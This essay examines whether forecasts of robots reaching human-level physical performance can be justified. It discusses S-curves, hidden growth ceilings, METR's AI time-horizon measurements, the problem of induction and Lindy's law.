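# Can we know in advance that robotics progress will not slow down? How forecasts of robot capability are justified

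## What is being forecast, and what it would mean to show it

Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered machine that senses itself or its surroundings and acts physically on the world. Researchers, company heads and journalists often forecast when robots will do physical work as well as people do, and they usually name a year. Suppose someone names 2035, arguing that robots have been improving at a steady rate and that nine more years at that rate would be enough. A critic replies that nobody can show that progress will not slow down before then. Whether this objection weakens the forecast depends on what the critic means by "slow down" and "show", and on what the robots of 2035 would have to do.

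Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee had nearly this argument in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Lee writes the publication Understanding AI. They discussed when AI systems could run and expand their own factories, mines and power plants with no human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years, because he thinks things in the physical world keep taking longer than people expect. Ten years ago, he says, the driving software of the robotaxi company Waymo handled 99% of cases correctly, and observers thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%, but the date it would get there turned out to be very hard to predict.

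Cotra then asked Lee whether one should extend the trend in a simpler case, where everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and factories built 1,000 of them one year, 2,000 the next and 4,000 the year after. Lee mostly said yes for production volume and cost, but not for durability, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is useless however many are built. On this point at least, they disagree about which quantities have a trend worth extending.

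### The target

Forecasters mean very different things by human-level robots. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was asked how long humanoid robots would need to match human-level ability. He said "This year," according to TechSpot (2026), which added that Nvidia's business depends heavily on advances in robotics. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Patel pressed Sergey Levine, a roboticist and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, for a median estimate in September 2025, and Levine gave five years for a robot that runs a household by itself. When Patel inferred that such a robot could do most blue-collar work, Levine declined to say what share of all physical labour robots would be able to do. Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree expects humanoids to manage up to 80% of household tasks within ten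 years at most, as Parkiet's *Kolejny rynek czeka na „moment ChatGPT”. Popłyną miliardy dolarów. Szansa dla Polski?* reported in October 2026. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* goes furthest, describing robots that are better than the best human manual labourers at every task.

The OECD rates robot manipulation, which means grasping, moving and changing objects, on a five-level scale. A level 5 robot works in any environment as precisely, efficiently and robustly as a skilled person, under strict time limits. A level 4 robot can unload a dishwasher, but less efficiently than a person. Human physical performance, then, means doing the physical tasks people do, with a success rate, speed and range of settings comparable to theirs. A forecast of it has to name the tasks and the standard used.

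If a forecast leaves out the standard for success, the same result will support opposite verdicts. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published fifteen household challenges for humanoids, which he expected to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reported that Physical Intelligence completed eleven within months. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, put the average reliability on the company's challenge tasks at around 52%. They also found no demonstration that the robot that had turned a key in two particular locks could open any others. Success with objects, places or tasks that were not in a robot's training is called transfer.

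What robots can do is also a separate question from how many there are. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) assume that robots can already do most manual tasks, and then ask how many such robots factories could build. Six years before the conversation, Lee watched Starship's sidewalk delivery robots work well and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They still aren't, although the company is now far bigger.

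### What controls a robot

Most industrial robots today follow either a script or a human operator. A scripted arm welds the same joint on thousands of car frames. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, as surgeons do with some instruments. Teleoperation also provides training data, because a learning system can learn to imitate the operator from a record of what the robot sensed and what the operator made it do.

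Such records help to train robot foundation models, which developers first train on broad data ("pretraining") and then adapt to particular tasks. One common type, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers typically start from a model that already connects pictures with text and fine-tune it on robot data (Powrie, 2026, *How AI is transforming human robots*). Others start from models that generate video, or train on very large numbers of simulated robots. Simulation is cheap, but it often fails to reproduce the messiness of physical settings, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Rivière and Denain report that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now uses a pretrained model, but still fine-tunes it on each task for the best performance.

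General AI models, the kind behind chatbots, can work out where an object belongs or keep track of a plan with many steps, and pass commands to a model that handles the movements. The humanoid maker Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose. Levine told Patel that once his team's robot was competent enough, people could also improve it by standing next to it and giving it spoken instructions, such as to put the cup in the sink. General models may also be starting to take on the movements themselves, since Parkiet credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with unprecedented abilities in physical manipulation.

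Locomotion (walking and other ways of getting around) is a different ability from manipulation, and progress in one is weak evidence about the other. As Lee understands it, dancing, though hard for many people, is fairly easy for robots because it is "just physics", whereas picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. The roboticist Ken Goldberg told The Robot Report that even lifting a glass is still extremely difficult. The robot has to perceive precisely where the glass is, move its fingertips there and close them in the right way. Commercial use shows the same difference, with delivery and inspection robots already at work while most tasks that involve handling objects remain in the laboratory.

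### Exponential growth and S-curves

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period. Cotra's imaginary factories double their output each year, so if they started at 1,000 robots a year, they would be building 1,024,000 a year ten years later. If their annual output grew by 1,000 robots each year instead, it would reach 11,000 in the same time.

The doubling time is how long a quantity on such a trend takes to double. Say a robot can complete tasks that take a person one minute, and that this length doubles every six months. After eighteen months it can complete eight-minute tasks, and after five years it can complete tasks that take about 17 hours.

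No physical quantity can grow exponentially for ever. An S-curve, or sigmoid, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the usual example of an epidemic, in which cases multiply until few people are left to infect. Robot adoption could follow the same curve at a company with 1,000 packing stations, ten of which have a robot at the start. Year by year, the number of stations with a robot might go 10, 20, 39, 75, 139, 244, 393, 564, 721, 838, 912, and continue towards 1,000. The inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, comes at 500 stations, during the seventh year. The company adds 149 robots in year six, 171 in year seven and 157 in year eight.

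A forecast that extrapolated the early doublings would have been too high even before that. The count rises by only 76% between the fourth and fifth years, although the company is still adding more robots each year than the year before. An exponential forecast depends on the doubling time, which on an S-curve lengthens well before the inflection point.

### What counts as a slowdown

A slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate at which a stated measure of robot capability improves. Without the measure, the word has no definite meaning. Powrie reports that the winning robot in Beijing's half-marathon took 2:40:42 in 2025 and 50:26 in April 2026. Another cut in the same proportion would bring the time under 16 minutes, which means running at about 80 kilometres an hour. Improvement in that finishing time will almost certainly slow, but this won't show whether robots are getting better at other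 tasks, such as buttoning shirts.

Whether progress appears to slow also depends on the period examined. Astral Codex Ten interprets the airspeed record as the work of three or four generations of engine, each of which improved, reached its limit and was replaced by the next, until the record stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. An observer who looked only at the last years of the propeller would have found a slowdown, although the record went on to climb with jets.

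People who say that progress "might slow" don't distinguish between a fall in the growth rate, a plateau and a missed deadline. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) separate the first two. In their "slows" scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than before. They compare this to antibiotics, where discoveries became rarer once researchers had exhausted the easy finds. In "stalls", capabilities level off, as the speed of passenger aircraft did at around 500 knots. They estimate that by mid-2030 an AI system controlling a simulated robot arm could succeed more than half the time at tasks that take a person two working days if the present rate continues, one hour if it slows and three minutes if it stalls.

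Robots can miss a deadline without either event. In the scenario where progress simply continues, Hobbs and colleagues still give robots only 3 out of 5 for manipulation in 2030, with 5 as the human level. The scores are hypothetical, but in that scenario a person who had promised human-level manipulation by 2030 would be wrong even though nothing had slowed down. They would have misjudged the starting point, the rate of progress or the distance still to cover.

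A forecast can also come true even if progress slows. Suppose a forecast needs eight doublings of six months each and allows six years for them. If every doubling takes 30% longer, robots arrive after 5.2 years instead of four, which is still within the forecast. The forecaster in the opening dispute therefore assumes only that progress will not slow too much too soon, which is a weaker assumption than the critic suggests.

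### Three meanings of "shown"

In the strictest sense, to show something is to prove it from what is already known. Proving that robots will keep improving until 2035 would require a premise that guarantees it, and nobody has one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even the scaling laws of AI, which describe how models have improved as developers added data and computing power, are patterns in past data and don't guarantee what will happen next.

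Showing a claim can also mean showing that it is probable. An Astral Codex Ten essay does this for AI progress in general. If we know only that the trend has run for seven years, and that trends tend to last about as long again as they already have, the chance that this one ends within two years is 22%. The assumption can be disputed, and the essay includes some puzzlement about what it means for AI. Still, the result is a probability with a stated reason, so a critic can say which part is wrong.

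The remaining sense of showing a forecast to be true is confirming it after the fact. In 2035 somebody can test the robots, provided that everyone agreed on the tasks beforehand. Confirming a slowdown takes even longer, because a lasting fall in the pace of progress looks like one bad year at first.

A forecast needs evidence that makes it probable. Confirmation comes too late to help anybody who has to decide now, and a demand for proof would rule out every forecast about technology, including the forecast that progress will slow by 2035. The critic is right that nobody can prove continued progress or confirm it ahead of time. But to conclude that the forecast is unjustified, the critic must also argue that the evidence fails to make it probable.

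Hobbs and colleagues judge the evidence insufficient to discount any of their scenarios, from a plateau to an acceleration. This does little to support the critic, because they assign no probabilities, and a plateau that nobody can rule out might have a 5% chance or a 50% chance. The forecaster still needs evidence that progress will continue, and the lack of proof that it will slow is not such evidence.

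There are four main positions on where the evidence points. The first is that the early part of a curve does not reveal where it will bend, so no record of past progress can show in advance that progress will last. Defenders of extrapolation agree that every trend bends eventually, but they reply that people who try to predict when have often picked too early a date, so the past rate is the better default. A more pessimistic group expects robots to fall behind their own trends because physical skill is hard to learn from the data available. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a language model, and robot data comes nowhere near that amount. Optimists expect progress to be faster than the old trends suggest. They think general AI models can take on much of the programming and physics behind robot simulation well before those models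 match people at everything else, as a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* argued.

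## The case that continued progress cannot be shown in advance

The critic in the opening dispute says that nobody can show, before 2035, that robotics will keep up its pace until then. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A forecast that extends the trend to 2035 assumes that progress will not slow too much before then.
2. The only evidence for or against this assumption is the record of past progress.
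3. That record fits curves on which progress continues until 2035 just as well as it fits curves on which progress slows long before.
4. Evidence that fits both kinds of curve equally well cannot show which kind is right.
5. Therefore nobody can show before 2035 that the assumption is true.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The critic can offer the most support for the premise that the record fits both kinds of curve. Philosophers defended a very general version of this premise long before robots existed, and a more recent statistical version is harder to dismiss.

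### Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

David Hume raised the general problem in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because past loaves have, and Hume asked what justifies that expectation. Logic alone does not, since a loaf that looks like all the others could be poisonous without contradiction. Appealing to experience is circular, because anyone who argues that the future will resemble the past because it always has is assuming the principle they need to support. Hume thought people expect the future to be like the past out of habit and could hardly live otherwise, but the habit does not prove that the expectation is correct.

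Nelson Goodman raised a further problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Even if we grant that the future will resemble the past, we still have to say in which respect. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is green, and therefore also grue. These emeralds fit both the rule that all emeralds are green and the rule that all emeralds are grue, but the two rules imply different colours for emeralds not examined by then.

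Most people feel that "grue" is a cheat. Goodman's own reason for rejecting it was, roughly, that "green" has a long history of use in predictions that came true, and "grue" has none. That may be enough for emeralds, but it doesn't help with robots. "It doubles every year" and "it doubles every year for a while and then levels off" are both ordinary descriptions with long histories of successful use, so a forecaster can't reject the S-curve on the same grounds.

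### Growth with a hidden ceiling

The statistical version comes from Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. They describe the growth of a quantity y with the equation

y′ = k · H(y) · y

where y′ is the speed at which y grows and k is its initial growth rate. H is the damping term, which is 1 when y is tiny and falls to 0 as y approaches its ceiling, L. As long as H stays close to 1, the equation is practically y′ = k · y. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69 divided by k. An S-curve is what results when H starts to fall.

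Early measurements therefore give a fairly good estimate of k but very little information about the ceiling, L. In the logistic curve, the most familiar S-curve, H = 1 − y/L. Suppose y is the length in minutes of the tasks a robot can complete, starting at one minute. H then starts at 0.975 if the ceiling is 40 minutes and at 0.99975 if it is 4,000 minutes. To tell these cases apart at the start, a forecaster would have to detect a difference of about 2.5% in the growth rate and also know k exactly. Three perfect measurements would determine the whole curve, including the ceiling, but only if the forecaster already knew that it was logistic.

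Nothing guarantees that it is. Sandberg and colleagues give another damping term, for which even perfect measurements are no use: H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), meaning that H is whichever is smaller, 1 or 2 − 2y/L. Below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so H is exactly 1 and growth is purely exponential. Above half the ceiling, H falls in a straight line to 0. Damping therefore begins at 20 minutes if the ceiling is 40, and at 2,000 minutes if the ceiling is 4,000. If the length of task doubles every year at first, this is what happens:

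| Year | Task length with a ceiling of 40 minutes | Task length with a ceiling of 4,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 28.8 | 32 |
| 6 | 36.4 | 64 |
| 7 | 39.0 | 128 |
| 8 | 39.8 | 256 |

The two histories are identical until the robots reach 20-minute tasks, which takes a little over four years. Before that point, even infinitely many measurements without error could not determine the ceiling, because different values would have produced the same data. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentifiable.

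Sandberg and colleagues get a similar result without an artificial damping term, using two simulated epidemics in which the population is split into a small group (10%) and a large group (90%). In one epidemic, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group are immune, and people become infectious after a day. In the other, 10% of the small group and nobody in the large group is immune, but people in the large group take ten days to become infectious. The case counts match for about 18 days and then diverge enormously. Anyone forecasting from those 18 days would have made the same forecast for both epidemics, and would have been justified in doing so.

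Robotics could easily be like this. Robots might first master tidy, repetitive settings, then be held back in cluttered homes by a different problem that their early successes would not have revealed.

### What happens when people fit the curve anyway

Forecasters could leave the ceiling unspecified, but many fit an S-curve to estimate it, and their errors tend to go in one direction. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated outbreak as it unfolded. The real inflection point came at about day 20, but estimates made before then kept placing it close to the day of the estimate. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend towards twice the current level. This is largely the same mistake, since a logistic curve reaches its inflection point at exactly half its ceiling.

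As a result, a slowdown always seems about to begin. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production kept rising. Not all of them fitted S-curves directly, so the method doesn't explain all of these errors. In July 2020 a more sophisticated model of COVID-19 predicted that the pandemic would peak that October, with about 14 million infections in total. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote the following year, there had already been at least ten times as many infections.

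More data from the same part of the curve does little to help. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* describes a simulation of a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1 and slight measurement error. When the measurements stopped at or before the inflection point, the fitting software failed to find an answer, and adding more points did not help. When they continued some way past it, the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and when they continued further, the range narrowed to 0.90 to 1.18. The forecaster needs measurements from later on the curve, which are not available in advance.

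### The S-curve that AI models outgrew

AI software benchmarks supplied a real test in 2026. METR times skilled people on software tasks and runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's speed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

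Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disputed that this growth was exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 leading models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

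That comparison mostly reflects how the two sides measure error. METR fits its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. The S-curve is fitted by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, measured here in minutes. Predicting eight minutes for a model that manages four gives a squared error of 16, while predicting six hours for a model that manages three gives 32,400. The S-curve therefore matches the latest few models closely, because their errors dominate the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that data alone cannot rule out either view. They say they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile more than to make a forecast of their own. The version for the 2026 ICML conference has a less guarded title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

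Later models exceeded the curve. METR put the time horizon of o3, released in April 2025, at around 110 minutes, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts that of GPT-5, released that August, at 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon in June 2025 was therefore about two hours, and an S-curve of this type with its inflection point there should level off at about four hours. A METR employee reported in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.5 could already manage five-hour tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, reached 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2. Astral Codex Ten put the S-curve first in a list of misidentified sigmoids.

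One high score would not have refuted the fit. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR (2026) had also revised its task suite that January, and Lee's figure for GPT-5 is three hours, which would raise the implied ceiling to nearly six hours. But growth continued, so on METR's measure the inflection point of June 2025 was wrong. By May, METR was adding Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially,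 although models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement.

Ge and colleagues also had a model that treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic model and one for "reasoning", the step-by-step working that developers began to train into models in 2024. The first curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026, and total ability levels off soon afterwards unless there is another breakthrough. This model doesn't look any better after the November update. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a general index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A defender could reply that there must have been a breakthrough, but that reply is always available unless somebody says beforehand what would count as one.

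Growth was also faster than the original exponential of one doubling every seven months, and the METR employee who had made forecasts for 2026 found them much too conservative within a month. People also dispute whether METR's measure is the one that matters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research task its AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Even if that is true, it would not make the S-curve right, because Ge and colleagues fitted that curve to METR's tasks.

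### Four curves for one record

The failure of one S-curve leaves many others standing. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's results with four assumptions about how the ability of AI models develops over time. A steady rise in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The other three assumptions were a rise that accelerates, a flexible "power law" that can speed up or slow down, and a rise that levels off. All four fitted the past about equally well. Their average forecasts for when models would have a 50% chance at very long tasks were these:

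| Assumed development of ability | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

A commenter objected that the analysis left out the oldest models, and guessed that the steady curve and a slightly accelerating one would fit best over the whole period since 2019. The analyst added the missing models, which brought the scores of the four curves even closer together. The analyst also tried a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date. The data barely changed the analyst's initial estimate of that date, so they contained practically no information about it. The post says "Your priors rule here" about the choice between curves.

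This is a better argument for the critic than the June 2025 inflection point because it doesn't depend on finding a slowdown. Someone can read METR's whole record correctly, accept it, and still believe that AI will never manage month-long tasks.

The record establishes only one thing, which is roughly how fast the horizon has been growing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although some errors could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. We would expect something like this from Sandberg's equation, because early data are informative about k.

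Even a precise growth rate depends on the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, don't challenge the exponential growth, but they found that METR's tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than those that take about 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a tenfold increase. Measures of robot capability could have the same problem. A measure that doubled steadily while tasks got only slightly harder might slow down once difficulty rose faster, even if engineers kept improving the robots just as quickly.

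METR does not fit a logistic curve because it sees no sign that growth is slowing, and because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. Both points are right, but they are reasons to treat the ceiling as unknown, not to think it is far away.

### The same argument against the critic

If the record of robotics progress fits both curves that keep rising and curves that level off, that counts equally against optimism and pessimism about robots, though methodical sceptics see it as a point against optimism. The record also fits curves that level off late and at a high level of capability, so it doesn't support pessimism either.

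A critic who claims only that nobody knows can accept this. But people who use the argument usually go on to advise a government or a company not to plan for human-level robots by 2035, and that advice depends on a forecast of its own. If anything, the record of fitted S-curves is a reason to be suspicious of people who claim that progress is about to slow.

Another problem with Hume's version is that it applies equally to all predictions from past experience, including that bread will nourish us, that a bridge will hold and that the sun will rise tomorrow. It therefore gives no reason to trust robot forecasts less than these other predictions.

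The statistical version should not be dismissed as quickly, because it distinguishes robotics forecasts from predictions such as those of eclipses. Astronomers have watched many complete eclipse cycles, while a robotics forecaster is watching a single growth curve for the first time, and everyone agrees that it will level off at some point. Not knowing where that limit lies is a particular problem for forecasts of growth, and it gets worse the further ahead they go.

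### What is left for probability

The argument refutes any claim to have proved that progress will continue. Whether it also refutes the claim that progress will probably continue depends on how much evidence an unbroken trend provides, and it provides more than the critic's premises allow. The record fits badly with curves on which progress should have slowed already.

The damping term described earlier has no effect below half the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling could be 10, 40, 160 or 4,000 minutes, each with a probability of 25%. A forecast that robots will eventually complete 100-minute tasks then has a probability of 50%, because it comes true if the ceiling is 160 or 4,000. If robots reach 16-minute tasks without slowing, the ceiling cannot be 10. The other three remain equally likely, so the probability of the forecast rises to 67%. If growth continues undamped past 20 minutes, the ceiling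 cannot be 40 either, and on these assumptions the forecast is certain to come true.

An unbroken trend is therefore limited evidence. It rules out low ceilings one after another, but it doesn't change the relative probability of those that remain, because they all predict the same data so far. In the example, the robots' progress up to 16 minutes doesn't make a ceiling of 160 minutes more likely relative to one of 40 minutes, and the 67% comes partly from the equal probabilities chosen at the beginning. Someone who started with 70% on the ceiling of 40 minutes and 10% on each of the others would have reached only 22%.

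The critic can fairly ask where these starting probabilities come from. They might come from how long other trends have lasted, from a rule of thumb such as Lindy's law (a trend lasts, on average, about as long again as it already has), or from knowledge of what drives the growth. All of these are disputable, and Hume would say that they all ultimately rely on the past. But this objection is much smaller than the original one, because the forecaster only has to defend a number, which is possible, rather than give a guarantee. Sandberg and colleagues, who have strong reason to distrust growth forecasts, observe that business and policy would be impossible if people demanded overwhelming evidence before every decision.

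### Whether knowing the mechanism helps

The weakest premise is that the record of past progress is the only evidence. Forecasters often know something about why a quantity grows and what could stop it, and Sandberg and colleagues recommend using such knowledge as the main remedy for bad S-curves. For example, a disease cannot infect more people than there are. In a simple model where everyone mixes at random, herd immunity requires P(1 − 1/R₀) immune people, where P is the population and R₀ is how many people each case infects when nobody is immune. If R₀ is 3, that is two thirds of the population. The company with 1,000 packing stations can find the ceiling on robot adoption even more easily, by counting its stations.

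Sandberg and colleagues also tried to measure how much such knowledge helps. They took five noisy measurements from before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate, k, was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied its true value. But they had assumed at the start that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so their average guess was exactly right before they saw any data. The estimates also varied slightly more from trial to trial when k was known. Knowing the growth rate presumably does help, but this experiment is weak evidence of how much.

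Forecasters of peak oil had plenty of data and an excellent reason to expect a ceiling, because the amount of oil in the ground is finite, but they kept getting the date wrong. The claim that "no exponential lasts for ever" likewise implies that a limit exists, but not where it is. Knowing the mechanism behind a limit helps with a forecast for 2035 if we can use it to estimate when the limit will start to matter.

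Some arguments about AI do name a cause for the slowdown they predict. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the recent burst of progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. The reason was that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and a share cannot keep growing once it is large. The prediction may be wrong, but people can check its cause before the date arrives. The inflection point of June 2025, by contrast, was based only on the shape of the curve, with no cause to check.

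Hume would still object, because we know about mechanisms only from experience too. When we expect a motor that overheats under a given load today to overheat under it next year, we are again inferring the future from the past. But everyone who builds anything, including the critic, relies on such inferences. Knowledge of mechanisms at least sometimes avoids the problem of the hidden ceiling, and then the only doubt left is the general one about induction, which applies equally to whether bread will nourish us tomorrow.

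People do these physical tasks every day, so the laws of physics don't limit robots to below human performance. Today's motors, sensors and training methods might still be unable to reach that level, and an unbroken record of progress cannot rule that out. A critic who argues that they will stall before 2035 has to say which one will reach its limit, and why nobody will have replaced it by then.

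## The case for extrapolating the trend all the same

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in May 2026 that people should expect a trend to continue unless they have a specific reason to think it will stop. He was answering critics who respond to charts of AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually level off.

Alexander thinks the best forecast comes from understanding what drives the trend. For the airspeed record, a good engineer could have worked out the limit of the last engines, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for whatever came next. Where nobody understands the process that well, he defaults to Lindy's law, which predicts that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some worrying level. He thinks they should either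 present a model of what drives progress and explain where other people's models go wrong, or explain why they reject the default.

### Solar forecasts before and after 2026

Alexander collects cases in which forecasters wrongly predicted that a trend was about to flatten. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. The International Energy Agency made the same mistake with solar power, forecasting in one annual outlook after another that installations would level off or even dip, when they kept growing. For years, simply extending the curve would have produced more accurate forecasts than the agency's.

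Within months of Alexander's essay, forecasters expected annual solar installations to fall. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reported that the IEA expects the world to install 547 gigawatts (GW) of solar power in 2026, down 14% from 634 GW in 2025. This would be the first fall in more than a decade. BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, although as late as August it had forecast 649. Both blame new rules in China that force solar and wind producers to sell their power on the open market at far lower prices than before. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) also cites policy changes in the United States and Pakistan. The IEA expects growth to resume in 2027, but so slowly that installations in 2030 will only match those of 2025.

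Extrapolation therefore worked for years and then failed without much warning. Installations still grew by 12% in 2025, to a record, according to Solarserver's *Globaler Photovoltaik-Ausbau im Jahr 2025 bei 664 Gigawatt* (2026). But the industry association SolarPower Europe did predict in June that they would fall in 2026, basing this mostly on Chinese policy, which is the kind of specific reason Alexander asks for.

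The failure is also smaller when measured by total capacity. The world's total solar capacity passed 3,000 GW in early 2026, having tripled in four years, a doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate it would reach 6,000 GW in mid-2028, whereas SolarPower Europe's forecast implies that it will get there in 2030. Someone who had extrapolated total capacity would be about two years out, which is a real error but hardly enough to discredit extrapolation.

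### Lindy's law

The law takes its name from a New York delicatessen where comedians guessed how long shows would run. Alexander explains it with geysers. A visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect an eruption in the next hour, but if the visitor knows only that it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a formula for such cases in 1993. Suppose a forecaster comes across a trend at a random moment in its life, so that the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend has lasted T years. It will end within t more years only if its whole life is shorter than T + t, and in that case more than T/(T + t) of its life is already over. The probability of this is

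1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

Alexander's 22% for AI progress is 2/(7 + 2), where 7 is the number of years since 2019, when he says the current era began. For the geyser that erupted ten minutes ago, the same formula gives a probability of 60/(10 + 60), or 86%, that it will erupt within the hour.

The physicist Carlton Caves found a flaw in this derivation, which he explains in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). The random-moment argument is correct for a trend whose age the forecaster does not know. Once the forecaster learns the age, the answer depends on how long trends of that kind usually last. The formula is still right if the share of trends that last longer than x years is proportional to 1/x. Then half of the trends that reach seven years also reach fourteen, and seven ninths of them reach nine. But this is an assumption about how long trends last, and picking a random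 moment does not support it.

The assumption also affects what "about as long again" means. Setting t equal to T gives a probability of one half, so T is the median remaining life. The mean is infinite under this formula because a few trends last enormously long. More generally, the share of trends that outlast x years could be proportional to 1/xᶜ. *Beethoven, The Beatles, and Beyoncé* gives the expected total life of something that has reached age b as bc/(c − 1), which is finite only if c is greater than 1. The mean remaining life equals the present age only if c is 2, and a seven-year-old trend would then have a 40% chance of ending within two years, instead of 22%. People who state Lindy's law in terms of averages and then use the 22% are mixing two different rules.

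*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) gives a better reason than the random-moment argument to expect something like Lindy's law. It shows that the effect arises even if a trend's yearly risk of ending never changes, as long as nobody knows how large that risk is. If half of all trends have a 30% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 5% chance, the average risk in the first year is 17.5%. After seven years most of the high-risk trends have ended, so a trend that is still running is probably a low-risk one. Its estimated risk for the next year is therefore about 8%, although its actual risk has not changed.

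Ord also notes that experiments have confirmed the effect for some categories of things and not for others. Caves gives an example where it fails. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs owned by people in his department, picked the six that were over ten years old, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's formula gives each dog an even chance of doing so, and Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet, because everyone knows roughly how long dogs live. He concludes that people should use the formula only when they cannot identify any time scale.

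Nobody knows how long trends in robot capability normally last, but people do know some of what affects how long the current one lasts, such as how much money investors have committed and how fast companies can collect training data.

### How old is the trend in robotics?

To apply the formula to robots, a forecaster has to say when the trend began. The first industrial robot started work in a General Motors factory in 1961. Robot foundation models date from about mid-2023, when Google DeepMind presented RT-2, an early vision-language-action model. Someone might also be following scores on a benchmark that began in July 2026. These starting dates give very different results in December 2026:

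| Start of the trend | Age | Chance that it ends within two years | Chance that it is still running after nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial robot, 1961 | 65 years | 3% | 88% |
| Robot foundation models, mid-2023 | 3.4 years | 37% | 27% |
| Benchmark begun in July 2026 | 5 months | 83% | 4% |

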